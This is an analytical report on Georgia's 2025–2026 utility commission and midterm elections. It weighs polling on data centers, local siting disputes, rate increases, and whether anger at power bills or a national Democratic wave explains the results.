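The same center had polled each party's primary voters in April. About 53 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats disapproved of having a data center in their community, Capital B reported. Each poll had 1,000 respondents and a 3.1-point margin of error, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Interactive* (2026) on Republican voters and its *Interactive* (2026) on Democratic voters. The April figures on AI come from the newspaper's *Georgia wrestles with how to govern AI without stifling innovation* (2026). The national figures by party come from Capitol Beat, which cited a summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania's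 Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Position | Republicans | Democrats | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapprove of a data center in their community (Georgia primary voters, April) | 53% | 75% | – |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (U.S., summer) | 54% | 69% | 61% |
| Oppose more data centers in Georgia for AI (likely voters, October) | 47% | 79% | 61% |
| Want government rules for AI (Georgia primary voters, April) | 67% | 78% | – |
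| Want more government regulation of AI (likely voters, October) | 61% | 82% | nearly 70% |

In Georgia polls, the gap between the parties grew between April and October from 22 points to 32 on data centers and from 11 to 21 on AI. The polls are weak evidence of a trend, because they asked different questions about data centers and because people who vote in primaries are not typical of their parties. The campaign may still have pushed Republicans and Democrats apart. Some Republicans may also have objected to a data center near their homes while accepting one in another county.

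Opposition to data centers seems to have grown during 2026. In an online poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters that ended on March 2, 47 percent opposed data centers in or near their community and 31 percent supported them, according to Emerson College Polling's *Collins Leads GOP Senate Primary; Lance Bottoms ahead in Democratic Governor Primary*. Nationally, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer, and only 14 percent supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. Americans' views on regulating AI barely changed over the same months, so the growing hostility to data centers was probably not just a side effect of growing fear of AI. The hostility also grew nationally, so Georgia Power's rates can't fully explain it.

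### Who should pay, and whether to pause

People can oppose a nearby data center without wanting the state to stop all construction, and some may welcome data centers that cover their own costs. Michael Fleming, a lifelong Democrat in Douglasville, told Donastorg that he supported building data centers, but only with regulation.

The parties came closest to agreement on cost. AARP asked Georgia voters aged 50 and over whether state policymakers should ensure that residential customers "do not pay for the costs of serving new large data centers." Eighty-five percent of respondents agreed, and 71 percent of all respondents agreed strongly. AARP did not publish the answers by party, but Republicans made up 45 percent of respondents. Only 15 percent of respondents disagreed or had no opinion. Even if all of them were Republicans, about two-thirds of the Republicans surveyed must have agreed.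 The same voters preferred Jackson to Bottoms by 55 percent to 42.

The question was worded in a way that made agreement easy, since few people want to pay a technology company's costs. It also omitted what the state might give up by insisting on full payment, such as jobs or tax revenue. Still, the result shows that a voter could share the critics' main demand on bills and plan to vote for a Republican who opposed a pause.

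Support for a statewide pause is much harder to measure. Capital B reported that about 83 percent of Georgians surveyed by Science for Georgia backed one, and that at least three-quarters wanted transparency laws and legal protection from data centers' infrastructure and power costs. Capital B did not report how many people answered, how the group found them, what it asked or who paid, so the survey can't establish what Georgians in general thought.

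Science for Georgia also campaigns on the issue. In *Georgians deserve accountability and transparency on data centers*, its executive director, Sharma (2026), called for protections before the state approves more data centers. She wrote that large industrial customers drive up everyone else's average fuel costs by 5 to 11 percent, presenting the PSC staff's projection for 2028 as something already happening.

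The 83 percent is 22 points higher than the share of likely voters who opposed more data centers in the October poll. Both figures could be right, because someone might want a pause for study without opposing construction in the long run. But national polls suggest that support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, 57 percent preferred clear rules and 23 percent preferred a moratorium. The wording favored the rules, because it described them as including community input and protection against higher bills but mentioned no benefits of a moratorium.

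When researchers at Caltech asked 2,187 Americans in March about a national ban on data centers, 45 percent weren't sure, 35 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it.

### Disputes in three counties

Forsyth, a small city in mostly Republican Monroe County, annexed rural land and later approved it for a data center. Greg Head lives across the street from the site but outside the city limits, so he can't vote for the officials who made the decision. He normally votes Republican and sits on the county's development authority. In *AI goldrush collides with voter backlash in Georgia* (Hernandez and Miller, 2026), Head said he did not oppose data centers in general but wanted them in "a proper place." He said he would rather have one across the road than a shipping warehouse, which would bring more traffic.

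The county's Republican chairman, Noah Harbuck, supports the project. He compared opposition to data centers with some Christians' refusal to vote for anyone who supports abortion, although he thought most people didn't care. Former mayor Eric Wilson lost a special election for the state Senate in early 2026 to Steven McNeel, who opposed the industry's tax breaks and wanted safeguards against higher utility rates. Harbuck said voters had associated Wilson with the data center. Wilson agreed that it was a factor but said it was hard to tell how large.

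In neighboring Jasper County, the Republican chair, Mary Patrick, and the Democratic chair, Terry Saunders, worked together. Landowners wanted the city of Monticello to annex their property, and the two women feared that it would become a data center site. The county had a moratorium on data centers, but the city did not. The Current (2026) reported that the women signed joint messages with their party titles, calling neighbors to council meetings. Saunders could not remember working with Republicans since a tornado struck in January 2023. Blankenship reported that the women delayed the vote, but the council eventually approved the annexation.

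This is real cooperation, but on a narrow question. Nobody had announced a data center for the site, and the two chairs said they had not yet discussed wider issues such as who should pay for electricity.

In DeKalb County, a Democratic stronghold in metro Atlanta, residents opposed a data center proposed for Ellenwood, a predominantly Black community. Gina Mangham, an opponent, told Capital B that residents went to county commission meetings every week for a year. The commissioners rejected the project. In South Fulton, another majority-Black community near Atlanta, Yvonne Cole Boone saw the data centers as one more burden on a place that already lacked green space and grocery stores. Capital B also noted that lower-income Black households tend to have less efficient homes and heavier energy costs, so a rate increase would hurt them more.

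Residents of these counties often wanted the same local result for different reasons. Boone objected to adding industry to places that were already overburdened, while many rural opponents wanted to keep industry out of places that had little of it. Nikki Luke, a University of Tennessee sociologist, told The Current that newer opponents were learning from urban and environmental justice groups. In southwest Georgia, the herb farmer Lauren Dorminey recruited people from mostly Democratic Albany to oppose a 1,500 MW gas plant in Republican-leaning Mitchell County, arguing that "we all drink water and we're all on the same aquifer." Georgia Power hopes to buy electricity from the plant by 2030.

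Republican and Democratic local governments both acted on such objections. By April 2026, more than a dozen counties, including Clayton, DeKalb and Athens-Clarke, had adopted moratoriums, as had the cities of Roswell, Hampton and LaGrange, according to Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics*. Coweta, a Republican county southwest of Atlanta, had adopted one in May 2025 after a developer proposed a huge campus called Project Sail, according to Capitol Beat's *Impact of data centers in Georgia communities ‘a mixed bag’*.

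Concern varied even among people living near the proposed sites. In the town of Jackson, about 20 miles from the Monroe County projects, Hernandez and Miller interviewed nearly a dozen residents. Many said they didn't care about data centers, and even more said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Several were more worried about tourists visiting the filming locations of *Stranger Things*. The sample is too small to represent the town, but reporters who speak only to protesters at council meetings would miss residents like these.

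A community in rural south Georgia that had lost its largest employer and 70 percent of its tax base was recruiting a data center, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). Chris Clark, president of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, argued that data centers suit such places because they bring property tax revenue without filling schools or housing. This lends some support to Kemp's claim that poorer counties want the industry, but it is only one case.

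### The reasons people gave

People objected to data centers for reasons besides power bills. Opponents in the October poll most often cited the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and the use of water and electricity. Concern about electricity use may include worry about bills, but it can also mean fear of shortages or pollution from power plants. At a meeting in Albany, Renee Lynn, who fishes the Flint River, asked where a data center might go and said it would affect the river's fish and water levels.

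Land was another grievance. Residents of Howell Station, a historic Atlanta neighborhood beside the city's largest data center campus, objected to constant construction, tax breaks and the campus's demand for electricity. One was distraught that workers would clear most of a strip of trees for transmission lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *As data centers grow larger, so does pushback across Georgia* (2025). Luke said that some of the communities now fighting data centers had never dealt with eminent domain, the power to take private land for public uses such as power lines.

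Secrecy about the projects angered people in places that otherwise had little in common. Sharma wrote that people at town halls were angry because nobody would share details. In Effingham County, a Republican area near Savannah, OpenAI's announcement surprised many residents, who demanded more information and a greater say (Jones, 2026, *Warnock calls for Georgia data center moratorium*). A cheaper power contract would not have met that demand. Sharma also complained that House Bill 528, which would have required data centers to report their electricity and water use, taxes and permanent jobs, never received a hearing.

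McCorkle told Hansen after the election that hostility to data centers was a proxy for worry about affordability, and that people saw billionaires getting richer while they struggled to pay their own bills. This broader explanation may account for why the issue spread beyond the places where companies wanted to build, but not for Head's complaint about the city limits or Lynn's about the river.

### Republicans against Republicans

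Kemp defended the industry and its tax breaks, and Republicans in the legislature blocked attempts to pause those breaks two years in a row, Hansen reported. Republican critics wanted lawmakers to do more for customers. Chuck Hufstetler, the Republican state senator behind the failed bill to keep data center costs off households, argued that the bill could lower their rates. In April 2026 he told Hernandez and Miller that if his colleagues didn't protect consumers, "we'll see some bad outcomes in November."

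John Watson, a former chairman of the state Republican Party who now consults for the data center industry, thought the backlash was "absolutely reversible" with a better information campaign. As part of an industry campaign, a group called Connected Georgia released a 30-second advertisement that drew more than 2 million views in about four weeks, according to News From The States. The Georgia Chamber also formed an alliance to brief policymakers, and Clark acknowledged "a lot of backlash and a lot of negative PR." The October poll suggests that these efforts had not won over the public, though opposition might have been higher without them.

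Hufstetler's position allowed for continued construction. He disagreed with Kemp mainly about who should pay and whether the law should guarantee it. Mike Collins, the Republican nominee for Senate, took a position closer to Jackson's. He told an audience in Augusta that the country needed data centers to compete with China but that each should be "a local decision," Capital B reported.

### Local consent or a statewide pause

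*Data Center Debate Draws Contrast Between Democrats and GOP in Georgia* (Buis, 2026) describes a growing divide between the parties' leaders over policy. Bottoms wanted a statewide pause, while Jackson wanted each community to decide. Jackson told the Georgia Chamber that properly structured data center deals could eliminate property taxes in at least 70 counties. If he was right, a pause would be very costly.

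The policies were more alike than the slogans. In August, U.S. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium that officials could lift for projects with safeguards on utility bills, transparency and pollution, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. Jackson's conditions addressed many of the same concerns. Warnock would halt construction until a project qualified for an exception, while Jackson would let communities approve projects that met his conditions.

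Local consent also depends on who counts as local. Forsyth's elected officials had approved the data center across from Head's house, but he couldn't vote in their elections. Monticello's annexation could exempt land from Jasper County's moratorium. A statewide pause would stop projects in both places, but it would also keep the south Georgia community from using a data center to replace its lost tax base.

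Republicans made up a substantial share of those who opposed more data centers, though Democrats made up a far larger one. Among Republican likely voters, 47 percent were opposed. If Republicans were 36 percent of likely voters, the Republicans opposed were about 17 percent of the electorate and a little over a quarter of all opponents. Many more Republicans agreed that households should not pay for data centers, including at least two-thirds of the party's older voters. It is unclear how many Georgia Republicans wanted a statewide pause.

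## What moved the voters: three explanations tested

The official returns fit a national Democratic wave better than a backlash over power bills. The two Democratic PSC candidates won by about as much as Democrats running for comparable offices, and Republicans would probably have lost control of the commission even if electricity had not been an issue. But comparing Democrats with one another can't detect an issue that helped all of them. The 2025 special elections are somewhat better evidence that bills mattered.

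### The three explanations

Many commentators attributed the result to data centers. Bethea's November 30 column is headlined "Data center hostility motivates voters," and its summary mentions fears of rising utility costs. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, an article for The Intercept, Mansoor (2026) presented hatred of data centers as the main lesson of the midterms nationally. An analysis from The Conversation, which Talking Points Memo republished as *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), makes the more modest claim that the backlash "helped."

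Even some advocates of this view accept that Democrats had other advantages. Pat Garofalo of Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies, wrote in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) that high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party all pointed to a Democratic victory. The size of the victory surprised him.

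If data centers and electricity bills moved many votes on their own, Democrats running for the PSC should have done better than Democrats running for offices with no authority over electricity. Their advantage should have been largest among Georgia Power customers and near disputed projects.

Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters thinks data centers stood for a wider worry about affordability. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) made a similar argument in August, noting that candidates were linking electric rates to the cost of living. It also cited fears that AI would take jobs and that ordinary people had no say over the technology. Data centers are easier to oppose than AI itself because they need local permits. If this explanation is right, voters should have ranked the cost of living above data centers, and Democratic PSC candidates should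 have had little advantage over Democrats running for other offices, because the same worry would have helped them all.

The third explanation is that voters were punishing Donald Trump's party in every race, including those for the PSC. Bluestein and colleagues asked whether the Republican collapse was a temporary backlash against Trump or a lasting realignment, and neither possibility depends on electricity. If this explanation is right, the swing should be similar for every office and in every kind of county, and the Republicans closest to Trump should do worst.

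The explanations overlap. Swartz wrote about both a "national blue wave" and a backlash over power bills in the same article. A voter angry about a power bill might also have been angry about grocery prices and blamed Trump for both. Edwards said she won because voters were "sick and tired of what's going on" and wanted something better for their families, which would fit any of the three explanations.

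### How the PSC Democrats compared with the ticket

Hubbard received 66,953 more votes than Bottoms, and Edwards received 26,044 more. Both trailed Ossoff, Hubbard by 128,188 votes and Edwards by 169,097. Democrats running for less prominent offices make a better comparison, because Bottoms and Ossoff both ran expensive campaigns in which voters learned a great deal about them and their opponents.

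Those races differed in one obvious way. Republican incumbents were defending four of the offices, while three had no incumbent on the ballot.

| Race or group of races | Incumbent running? | Democratic margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant governor, secretary of state, attorney general (average) | No | 11.5 |
| Labor, schools, insurance, agriculture (average) | Republican | 8.7 |
| PSC District 5 (Edwards) | No | 10.7 |
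| PSC District 3 (Hubbard) | Democrat | 12.8 |
| Governor (Bottoms) | No | 8.7 |
| U.S. Senate (Ossoff) | Democrat | 18.1 |

Edwards's winning margin was 0.8 points smaller than the average for Democrats in the three other open races below governor. Hubbard's was 1.3 points larger than that average, but he was the incumbent. Republican incumbents' losing margins were 2.8 points smaller than those of Republicans running for open seats. If holding office had helped Hubbard as much, he would have won by about 14.2 points instead of 12.8.

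The incumbency adjustment is rough. Hubbard had been a commissioner for only ten months, and his opponent, Fitz Johnson, had served for four years before that. Edwards also faced more than $3 million in outside spending for Josh Tolbert, which may have hidden some of the benefit she got from anger about bills. Margins in the seven less prominent races ranged from 7.7 to 11.9 points for reasons unrelated to electricity, and an advantage of two or three points for PSC candidates could easily go undetected amid that variation.

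It isn't plausible that anger specific to the PSC decided Edwards's race. She won the seat that changed control of the commission by 10.7 points, and every other Democrat running for state office won by at least 7.7. For that anger to have been decisive, she would have had to be on course to lose without it while all the others were winning.

Ordinary ticket-splitting could also account for the differences between Democrats. *Democrats optimistic they can overcome split-ticket voters cutting into Ossoff’s downballot effect* (Parks, 2026) cites a University of Georgia study that found 6.1 percent of the state's voters split their tickets in 2022. Hubbard's lead over Bottoms equals 1.6 percent of the votes for governor, and Ossoff's equals 4.7 percent. Both figures are minimums for ticket-splitting, because someone who voted for Hubbard and Jackson cancels out someone who voted for Bottoms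 and Johnson.

The PSC races also drew slightly fewer votes than those for other state offices. The District 3 race drew 35,183 fewer votes than the governor's race and the District 5 race 29,118 fewer, the two largest drops for any state office. The labor commissioner's race came next, with 27,992 fewer, while the attorney general's race drew only 5,175 fewer. If voters had come out mainly to change the PSC, they would hardly have skipped its races more often than the one for agriculture commissioner. Still, both PSC drops were less than 1 percent, so few voters considered those races too minor to vote in.

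### The pause and the governor's race

Bottoms promised a pause on data centers, the boldest promise on the issue from any statewide nominee, but she did worse than most of the Democratic ticket. Her margin was 2.8 points smaller than the Democrats' average in the three less prominent open races. The promise may have won her votes, but she did not outperform Democrats running for offices with no say over data centers.

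Her opponent, Rick Jackson, was probably part of the reason. He increasingly presented himself as Governor Kemp's heir instead of Trump's loyal deputy, according to *Angry voters put Georgia’s GOP grip to the test, AJC poll says* (Bluestein, 2026). Mike Collins, the Republican nominee for Senate, campaigned as "MAGA Mike" and promised to stand with the president at every turn. In the October poll, 94 percent of Republicans supported Jackson and 86 percent supported Collins. Jackson also did much better with independents.

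Jackson and Collins both favored local decisions on data centers over a statewide halt, yet Collins lost to Ossoff by 18.1 points and Jackson lost to Bottoms by 8.7. Data centers can't easily explain that gap. Closeness to Trump can, but Ossoff's incumbency and Bottoms's record as mayor of Atlanta can too, so the contrast supports the wave explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Could the issue have helped every Democrat?

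The comparison between offices has one serious weakness. Someone furious about a power bill may decide that Republicans have run Georgia for too long and vote against all of them. That voter would add a vote to both Edwards and the Democrat running for agriculture commissioner, so the difference between their totals would not reflect the bill's effect.

Democrats' share of the vote rose by between 8.4 and 11.7 points from 2022 in each of the eight state offices outside the PSC. The governor's race had almost the smallest gain, at 8.45 points, although Republicans had lost the advantage of Kemp's incumbency. Data centers could have caused most of these gains only if the issue moved voters by nearly the same amount whether or not a candidate talked about it.

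Democrats also made large gains in other states. By Garofalo's count, they took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio as well as Georgia, along with Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa. Georgia Power's rates can't have caused the results outside Georgia. A national backlash against data centers could have contributed to them, but so could Trump's unpopularity, and that explanation doesn't assume that data centers swayed voters in places with few of them.

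### What county results can and can't show

Ossoff did much better in some counties than Kamala Harris had in 2024. Trump carried Spalding County, south of Atlanta, by roughly 17 points that year, and Ossoff won it by 3. Houston County, where Trump held a rally ten days before the election, also voted for Ossoff after backing Trump by double digits in 2024. It is the home of Sonny Perdue, whose election as governor in 2002 began the long period of Republican control.

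The largest swing in the state, 31 points, was in Whitfield County. Its main city, Dalton, has its own electric utility, and a cooperative serves much of the surrounding area, so the PSC doesn't set most households' rates there. Anger at Georgia Power is therefore an unlikely explanation for the swing, though voters could still have worried about data centers or their own utility's prices.

Fayette County's vote is weak evidence for the data center explanation. QTS, a data center company, has built one of Georgia's largest campuses there, and the county voted for both Ossoff and Bottoms. But Democrats might have won it without the campus, because Republicans have been losing ground in Atlanta's suburbs since 2016 and Democrats had been trying to make Fayette competitive for years.

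Counties with disputed projects differ from other counties in too many ways for a simple comparison to work. Developers look for cheap land, transmission lines and access to Atlanta, so their projects cluster in fast-growing places at the edge of the metro area, where new residents may also be changing the politics. An analyst would need to compare each of these counties with similar ones that had no project, and to look at the PSC vote as well as the Senate vote.

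Even a strong county pattern would not show why individuals voted as they did. In a hypothetical county of 10,000 voters, 2,000 live near a proposed data center, and the Democratic share rises from 40 to 50 percent, a gain of 1,000 votes. That gain could come entirely from half of the voters near the site switching parties, or entirely from one in eight of the other voters switching. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behavior from group totals the ecological fallacy.

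Changes in who voted make county swings even harder to explain. Bluestein and colleagues found that Black participation rose sharply compared with 2022 while white turnout declined. Democrats also gained among white voters, and independents favored them decisively. A county could therefore have swung because residents changed their minds, because different residents voted, or both.

### What voters told pollsters

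Exit polls show that voters cared about data centers, but not that the issue changed many votes. More than half of voters nationally called data centers a major factor in the midterms, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats.

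Voters can name many issues as major factors, and CBS News found that data centers were not the most important one. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so for them the issue did not outweigh party. The October poll found that Democrats in Georgia were more likely to oppose data centers, which may largely explain the link between opposing them and voting Democratic.

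The same difficulty affects the evidence from Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers." CBS News (2026) reported that voters who opposed local data centers backed Brown, as did independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad. Ohio is still a better place than Georgia to look for an effect, because Brown made data centers central to his case against Husted.

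A poll from Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants data centers to run on clean energy, gives the data center explanation more support. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported the group's account of the survey, which Hart Research conducted in battleground districts. Voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, although neither party had led on the issue in August. They blamed data centers most for higher energy prices, ahead of Trump and the oil and gas industry.

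The change since August suggests that Democrats won an argument. They also spent $234 million of the $311 million that went to advertisements mentioning AI data centers, while Republicans spent $71 million. But people who have already decided to vote for a party tend to say they trust it on whatever issue a pollster names. To tell how much the data center issue added, we would need to know the Democrats' lead on other issues in the same districts. The group described data centers as a proxy for frustration over utility bills, which partly supports McCorkle's view.

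Inflation and living costs dominated Georgia voters' priorities in the October poll, Bluestein reported. Eppley (2026) reported in *Voter Voices* that likely women voters named the cost of living the most important issue facing the state. After the election, Main Street Independent's *Exit polls show affordability a top issue for many Georgia voters* (2026) relayed a similar finding from BBC News.

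A power bill is only one part of the cost of living. Eppley interviewed DeAnna Johnson, a new mother worried about paying $1,600 a month for day care. Rod Ochs, a consultant in Canton, complained to Bluestein about household bills "from utilities to food." Ochs is the sort of voter McCorkle has in mind, since he grouped power with groceries. Johnson's answer would count toward the same polling total even if she never thought about Georgia Power.

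The October poll also contains good evidence for a wave. A majority disapproved of Trump's performance, and nearly six in ten said the nation was on the wrong track. But a narrow majority thought Georgia was heading in the right direction, and close to 70 percent approved of Kemp, although he had spent the summer defending data centers and their tax breaks. People may approve of Kemp despite his views on the industry, but if data centers had been driving large numbers of voters away from Republicans, his popularity would probably have suffered too.

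Democrats then did better than the October poll had suggested in several races, not only the one for governor. Ossoff led by 8 points in the poll and won by 18, while Democrats in the open races below governor polled about even and won by 11 or 12. Whatever the cause, the poll was off by a similar amount for offices that had little in common. Nationally, too, early findings from the AP Voter Poll suggested that Trump's 2024 coalition was weakening and that young voters were moving away from Republicans, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

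### The 2025 result and the falling bill

The 2025 special elections are the best evidence that power bills moved votes, because no race for president, senator or governor competed for voters' attention. Kann and Swartz credited the Democrats' victories to campaigns about bills, which had risen dramatically under an all-Republican commission.

Almost everyone who cast a ballot voted in the PSC races, including people who came to choose a mayor. Of 1,581,077 ballots, only 16,791 had no vote for District 2 and 19,102 had none for District 3, according to the Georgia Secretary of State.

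A difference in turnout between the parties could have produced the whole result without anyone changing parties. Harris received about 2.55 million votes in Georgia in 2024, and Trump about 2.66 million. Hubbard's 982,156 votes in 2025 equal 39 percent of Harris's total, while Fitz Johnson's 578,474 equal 22 percent of Trump's. If those shares of Harris's and Trump's voters had turned out and all had voted for the same party again, Hubbard would have won by the same 26 points.

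Some voters surely switched, and bills may have been why so many more Democrats turned out. But Democrats were also eager to vote against Trump's party that month. Goldman treated data centers as an overlooked factor in Georgia's result and in the Democratic victories in Virginia and New Jersey on the same day. The same pattern would appear if Democrats everywhere had simply been more motivated.

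Most voters in some strongly Republican counties stayed with the party even when electricity was the only statewide issue. Republican Tim Echols won 76 percent of the vote in Appling, 59 percent in Atkinson and 80 percent in Bacon, three rural counties in southeast Georgia, according to official county figures from the Georgia Secretary of State. These counties are too few and too rural to represent the rest of the state, but they show that a campaign about bills has limits when candidates run under party labels.

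The timing of bill changes is harder to reconcile with the idea that voters were protesting prices. The PSC froze base rates in July 2025, four months before the first election, and cut the typical bill by $4.03 a month in June 2026, five months before the second. Republican candidates lost both times. If voters had been reacting mainly to the latest change in their bills, they should have given Republicans some credit.

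The bill reduction may have helped halve Hubbard's lead over Fitz Johnson in 2026, but the return of Republicans who had stayed home in 2025 would also have narrowed it. Statewide totals can't separate the two effects.

Voters may instead have compared their bills with what they remembered paying several years earlier. A cut of about $4 a month undid less than a tenth of the $43 increase since 2022, and hot weather can easily hide a saving that small. People who feared data centers were also thinking about plants that Georgia Power had not yet finished. A freeze ending in 2028 gave them little reassurance about 2029. So the freeze and the cut weaken the case that recent bills decided the election, but voters could still have been worried about future ones.

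### Why Georgia elects its regulators separately

Economists have a theory about why electricity might decide a vote like the one in 2025. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared states where voters elect utility commissioners with states where politicians appoint them.

Most people care more about taxes, schools or abortion than about utility regulation, while utilities care about it a great deal. Where a governor appoints the commissioners, voters must judge the governor on every issue with a single vote, and few will base it on power prices. A governor can therefore please the utility on rates and keep voters happy on other issues.

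Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer Party A on taxes, and 80 want a tougher utility regulator. If voters care more about taxes, Party A can win the governorship with 55 votes and appoint a lenient regulator. If voters elect the regulator separately, a lenient candidate can count on only 20 votes, so both parties have a reason to nominate someone tougher. Besley and Coate call having the governor appoint the regulator bundling, because voters must accept a party's utility policy along with the rest of its program.

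Researchers used several decades of data on electricity prices in U.S. states to test whether elections make regulators friendlier to consumers. Households paid less in states with elected regulators, after the researchers accounted for other differences between states that they could measure. This gives the idea some support.

States rarely switch between electing and appointing regulators, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing different states, and those that elect regulators may have had lower prices for some other reason. Lower prices are also not always better for customers over time, since holding rates too low can discourage a utility from maintaining its system. The study also predates the data center boom, and average household prices can't show whether a commission would make a few enormous customers pay for the power plants they need.

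Georgia complicates Besley and Coate's theory. Voters there have long elected their commissioners, yet the commission approved six rate increases between 2023 and 2025. No PSC election took place while those increases were coming in, so customers could not vote the commissioners out. When elections resumed in 2025, the result fit the theory, but a partisan gap in turnout would have produced the same result.

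Party labels are the other complication. Someone who knows nothing about Edwards or Tolbert can still vote for a party, which brings back much of the bundling that a separate election is supposed to remove. Edwards received 55.3 percent of the vote in 2026, and Tanya Miller, the Democrat running for attorney general, received 55.6 percent. Such a close match would be a coincidence if many Georgians had judged the PSC candidates on power prices alone.

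### The data that would decide it

Precinct returns would allow a much better test than county totals. An analyst could match each precinct to its electricity supplier and calculate how far Hubbard ran ahead of another Democrat there:

*PSC bonus = Hubbard's share − share for the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor*

Comparing two Democrats' results removes most of the effect of a Democratic wave, because a wave should lift both. If anger at Georgia Power moved votes in the PSC race, the PSC candidate's bonus should be larger in the company's territory than in precincts that cooperatives serve. Precincts near disputed data centers would allow a similar comparison.

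The statewide returns already limit what such a study could find. Hubbard received 56.4 percent and Josh McLaurin, the Democrat elected lieutenant governor, received 56.0 percent, so Hubbard's average bonus was 0.4 points. He could have had a large bonus among Georgia Power customers only if he ran behind McLaurin among other voters. For example, if Georgia Power customers were half of the electorate and gave him a bonus of 2 points, he must have run more than a point behind McLaurin among the other half.

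Anonymous records of individual ballots would show how many people split their tickets, for example by voting for both Jackson and Hubbard. Voters who did that are the most likely to have decided the PSC race separately. Net totals can greatly understate their number if others split their tickets in the opposite direction.

Neither kind of record can measure the effect of an issue that helped the entire Democratic ticket. That would take a survey of the same Georgians before and after the campaign. Interviewers would need to ask people which company supplies their power, how much their bill has changed, and their view of Trump. Before mentioning data centers, they would also need to ask what mattered most, because people readily agree an issue is important once an interviewer has raised it.

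One way to test the explanations is to compare two groups that disapproved of Trump equally and voted the same way in 2024, but one of which was much more worried about data centers. If that group moved further toward Democrats during the campaign, that would support the data center explanation. If worry about groceries and rent predicted the movement just as well, McCorkle's explanation would be better. If neither worry made much difference once opinions of Trump were held equal, the wave would be enough to explain the result.

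## What the new officials can change

The officials Georgians elected in November will have more influence over future power bills than over current ones. The PSC has the most direct control, but it isn't due to decide how to divide the cost of the new plants until late 2028. Bottoms can't set electricity rates. She may need the legislature's help to pause construction statewide, and Republicans still control the state Senate. Cities and counties can keep a data center off a particular site, but that has little effect on power bills.

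### The new PSC majority

From January 2027, three Democrats can outvote two Republicans, but only if all three agree. They will probably still hold the majority during the next rate case, because Republicans hold both seats on the ballot in November 2028 and none of the Democrats' terms ends before the end of 2030.

The commissioners have less freedom than legislators. The PSC is a quasi-judicial agency, as Swartz notes, so its members hear evidence before they decide, and Georgia Power can challenge their orders in court. Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* reports that experts expect tougher rules for large power users but think legal limits and slow energy planning may weaken the effect at first.

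| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | The outgoing commission is due to finish its review of what large customers pay for fuel |
| January 2027 | Edwards takes office and Democrats gain their majority |
| Pending | Georgia Power's request for up to 6,000 MW of additional capacity |
| Early 2028 | Georgia Power's next 20-year resource plan, on the usual three-year cycle |
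| By July 1, 2028 | Georgia Power must file a rate case |
| November 2028 | Voters fill the District 1 and District 4 seats |
| End of 2028 | The base-rate freeze expires and a decision on the rate case is due |
| From May 2029 | Georgia Power may ask to raise the approved cost of gas units due in November 2029 |

The rate case could come earlier if Georgia Power's expected return falls far enough to trigger the exception in the freeze.

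Hubbard told the climate news outlet Grist that one of his first priorities would be an "affordability docket," a series of hearings on why bills are high and how customers could save money. He said the Democrats would have to "triage" because there was so much to look into. The hearings would let the majority collect evidence well before the rate case, though they wouldn't lower bills by themselves. From January, the Democrats can also open the broader investigation of real-time pricing that Republicans voted down in July 2026.

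The new officials could affect the fuel part of the bill soonest, because the freeze doesn't cover it. However, the terms of the June 2026 settlement could make any cut temporary.

### New plants and old approvals

The majority will have the most power when Georgia Power asks to certify more capacity. The commissioners can approve less than the company wants or attach conditions. For example, three Democratic votes could make the next certification order require Georgia Power to carry a plant's cost until the demand for it arrives, as the staff proposed in 2025. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that the Democrats are targeting the company's gas expansion, and Swartz expects fights over cleaner energy and possibly nuclear power.

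Refusing a plant also carries risks. If the data centers come anyway, Georgia Power will have to buy more power or run its less efficient turbines longer, and either would raise the fuel charge. The Democrats would do better to ask which customers have signed contracts than to oppose new plants in general.

The PSC's December 2025 certification of the plants is much harder to undo. Edwards gives Hubbard and Alicia Johnson the third vote they lacked when they tried to reopen that decision in 2026, but the Democrats would probably also need a reason that could survive an appeal, such as canceled data center contracts. So far the evidence is against them, since Southern Company says customers have claimed all of the capacity.

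Canceling a plant also saves customers less as construction proceeds, because Georgia Power could still recover from them what it had already spent. Suppose a gas plant will cost $1 billion and its expected customer drops out. If the company has spent $200 million, canceling saves customers $800 million in construction costs, but they still pay $200 million for an unfinished plant. If it has spent $900 million, canceling saves only $100 million, and finishing the plant may be the better choice if anyone else can use the power.

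Hubbard seems to accept this. "Can't un-ring the bell of Plant Vogtle," he said of the reactors, according to 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026). He described the new majority's value as "better decision making going forward."

### Data center contracts

The PSC would also have trouble rewriting a signed contract, such as OpenAI's, and the companies could sue if it tried. But it may not need to, because a data center under the 2025 rules pays its minimum bill or the regular rate, whichever is higher, and the PSC can raise the regular rate.

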